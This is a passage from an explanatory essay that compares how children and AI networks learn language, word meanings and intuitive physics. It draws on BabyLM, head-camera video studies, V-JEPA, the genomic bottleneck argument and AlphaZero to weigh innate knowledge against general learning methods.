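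These failures are the best evidence from BabyLM for innate knowledge of language. But Bazin and colleagues conclude only that the models haven't refuted Chomsky's argument. The models' training also differs from childhood in ways that make the comparison uncertain. The models may go through the same text ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. About four-fifths of the best model's training text was not speech.

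The contest has also tested richer input, with disappointing results. In 2024 no entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' own example models. In 2025 some entrants let their models practise with feedback from a larger model, but these generally scored lower than models trained on text alone. Ordering the text from simple to difficult hasn't reliably helped either. The most effective entries changed the network's design or its training objective. This is only slight evidence that children have a better general method, because none of these changes closed the gap and feedback from a language model is a poor substitute for a parent. Most of the results also come from English. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced a new part of the contest that also covers Dutch and Chinese.

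### Learning words from a child's point of view

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on what one child saw and heard. The child wore a head-mounted camera at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of this video, about 1% of his waking life, with 37,500 transcribed remarks made to him.

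One part of the network turned each picture into a list of numbers, and another part did the same for each remark. Training made the two lists more alike when the picture and the remark came from the same moment, and less alike when they didn't. The network had no built-in assumptions about what words mean, such as that different words name different things. The researchers tested it by giving it a word and four pictures from the child's own recordings and having it choose the picture that matched.

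The network was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A similar network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web scored 66.7%. When the researchers shuffled the remarks so that they no longer matched the pictures, the score fell to 26.7%, so the network had learned from words and sights occurring together. It scored only 34.7% on unfamiliar objects against plain white backgrounds. Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that today's models don't need as much input as they get.

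The experiment shows that a simple general method can learn what some common nouns refer to, but not that a child could learn to talk this way. The network received written words, so it didn't have to find them in a stream of sound, and matching nouns to pictures is a small part of language.

In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) got worse results with far more video. They trained two kinds of network on 863 hours of video from head cameras worn by more than 30 children, then tested whether the networks could match words and sentences to pictures. The networks scored 53.6% and 50.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The same designs scored 67% and 62% after training on a comparable amount of captioned pictures.

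A caption describes its picture, but a parent may talk about Grandma's visit while the baby stares at a sock. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely words and pictures matched, the captions scored 0.92 and the children's videos 0.01. Learning to connect words with video didn't improve the networks' language. On text-only tests, one design scored 72.4% before this training and 71.4% afterwards, and the other lost about four points.

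Sight alone therefore gives little help to networks that learn by current methods. Lin and colleagues suggest that infants also use the results of their own actions and other people's gaze and pointing. If so, innate knowledge and richer input are hard to separate completely, because pointing helps only a baby who is inclined to look where people point.

### Learning how objects behave

Babies look longer at events that seem impossible, and Cosmides and Tooby took this as evidence of expectations that infants have from the start. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave a similar test to V-JEPA, a network trained on ordinary videos with parts hidden. The network learned to turn video into a compact description and to predict the description of the hidden part, rather than every missing pixel.

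The researchers then showed the network pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible. In one impossible video, a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. They measured the network's "surprise" as the distance between the description it predicted and the description of what happened next. They counted the network as right if the impossible video produced more surprise.

V-JEPA got 98% of the pairs right on one set of tests, 66% on another and 62% on a third, while untrained networks scored close to 50%. Smaller versions trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored over 70% on the easiest set. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system doesn't need built-in knowledge of objects to learn intuitive physics.

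That conclusion goes further than the results. The network was trained on each of those 128 hours about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of video. It also scored close to chance on collisions and solidity. Solidity, the idea that one object can't pass through another, was Cosmides and Tooby's own example.

Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, used a harder test with changing shadows and moving cameras. On this test, people scored 96% and guessing would score 50%:

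| Network | Training video | Score |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA trained by Su and colleagues | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| V-JEPA trained by Garrido and colleagues | 128 hours of tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | more than a million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |

Training on video like what a child sees made no noticeable difference, and neither did training on thousands of times as much video. Su and colleagues suspect that a learner has to act as well as watch. A network trained on recordings can't choose its own experiments, as a toddler does when she repeatedly drops her spoon.

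A different training method, however, can help a great deal. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) gave a network one complete video frame and a tenth of another from less than half a second later, and trained it to predict the rest of the later frame. The first frame showed what everything looked like, so the few visible patches of the second mainly added information about how things had moved.

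After training, simple fixed programs used the network to answer questions about a scene. To find the edges of a cup, for instance, a program shifts one patch of the cup and checks which other patches the network predicts will move with it. Trained on 868 hours of video from 34 children, the system picked out objects about as well as some systems trained on pictures labelled by people. It was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away. A version trained on 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks. With the same video, performance fell substantially when the researchers instead hid equal parts of both frames.

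The amount of data a network needs depends heavily on how it learns. But engineers wrote the programs that query this network, and the program for finding objects is built on the assumption that an object's parts move together, which psychologists think infants also assume. Aw and colleagues describe their system as a compromise, with a small innate framework and learned content. They tested only brief events, such as a hand pushing something, and not whether the system represents hidden objects as still existing. For early vision, though, their compromise seems more plausible than either an empty mind or a large store of innate facts.

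### Was evolution a long training run?

Some defenders of innate knowledge say it is misleading to count only the words a child hears, because natural selection trained the child's ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. This is partly true, since selection can build in facts that no one could learn in a lifetime. But apart from what they teach, parents can pass on only what fits in their genes.

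The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so recording it takes 2 bits:

3.2 billion × 2 bits = 6.4 billion bits = 800 megabytes

The genome is far too small to encode anything like a finished network. An adult brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its cells. Recording only whether each synapse was strong or weak would take one bit per synapse, or 12.5 terabytes in total, which is more than 15,000 times what the genome can hold. Even GPT-3's weights, which take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, would not fit in the genome.

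The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the "genomic bottleneck" in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). He still thought animals are born with some knowledge, since a colt can walk within hours of birth and spiders can hunt without being taught. He argued that genes contain compact rules for wiring a brain, and that the limited space in the genome favours rules that work in many situations. He thought AI researchers should look for such rules instead of relying so much on learning. In 2024 Zador and colleagues showed that a small network could generate the weights of a much larger one, which could then do its task fairly well before any training of its own.

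One reply to Zador is that the bottleneck is no argument against a general learner, because a learning method can also be very compact. In an extreme case, the code for a vision model fits into 280 characters. A defender of modules can reply that the genome's 800 megabytes could hold the text of more than a thousand novels, which leaves plenty of room for rules that build modules. Both replies are right. The limit rules out an innate list of connections, but it doesn't show whether the genes describe hundreds of specialized modules or one good learner with a few useful preferences.

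Evolution also lacks the calculation that determines which way to adjust each weight in training. Natural selection depends only on which animals leave more offspring, and for nearly all of its history it had no language to learn from. In this respect, evolution is more like engineers choosing a network's layout, training method and rewards than like the training itself. Children would then have an advantage because evolution found a better design, which might or might not contain knowledge of particular subjects. Aw and colleagues point out that a search program could find useful built-in structure for machines too, so engineers might not have to write it by hand.

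### Do models inherit human faculties from text?

Language models also have the advantage of learning from text written by people, which makes them poor evidence about the mind's starting point. A model may be copying habits that evolved modules gave those people, both in the card puzzles and in everything else it learns from text, so its success can't show that a general learner would have done as well without evolution's help. Children also learn from people who already have human faculties, but they hear far less from them than a model reads.

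A better test is a learner with no human examples to copy. AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with the rules of chess and a network with random weights. The network evaluated positions and suggested moves, and a search procedure explored where they might lead. The program played against itself, and training adjusted the network to predict the winner and to suggest the moves the search had favored.

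AlphaZero trained for nine hours, playing 44 million games of chess. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program with a great deal of human chess knowledge built in, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. The same method also produced champions at Go and at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Expert skill therefore doesn't have to come from human faculties, whether through genes or through text.

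But AlphaZero had a separate network for each game, so it was a general method, not a single system with many skills. Its engineers also built in the rules and the search procedure. Its practice would take a person even longer than reading GPT-3's training text: at an hour a game, 44 million games would take about 5,000 years. A computer can play that many because chess has exact rules and a clear result. Nobody can simulate friendships this way, and no system has yet acquired a language model's range of common sense without material that people made. V-JEPA learned from video rather than text, but people had chosen what to film.

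The inheritance objection is therefore strong against using a language model to argue that children have no innate knowledge, but weak against the model as a piece of engineering. The text already exists, and a company that wants a program to draft contracts doesn't need one that could have derived its knowledge of human society without that text.

### Children and machines

Pinker separated the science from the engineering, and his comparison should be judged differently for each. As a claim about people, it holds up well. Children don't learn language the way GPT-3 did, and no network has matched a five-year-old's grammar after training on only as many words as a five-year-old has heard. The reason is still unknown. The experiments with small amounts of data are compatible with innate knowledge, but they also show that general methods can learn more from such data than Pinker's comparison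 suggests, and that improving those methods lets them learn even more.

The claim that learners without built-in knowledge would need far more data has so far been right about AI. This would have counted against general-purpose AI only if engineers couldn't get the data, and for text they could. They also have to train a model only once before copying it for millions of users, whereas every child has to learn to talk from the beginning. Needing thousands of times as much data as a child therefore made training expensive but didn't stop engineers from building the models.

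AI's need for so much data matters more where data are scarce, as they are for housework. A robot that could learn from a few hundred hours of experience, as a toddler seems to, would be very valuable. Engineers might achieve this by building in some knowledge of objects, as Pinker would expect, or by finding a better general method.
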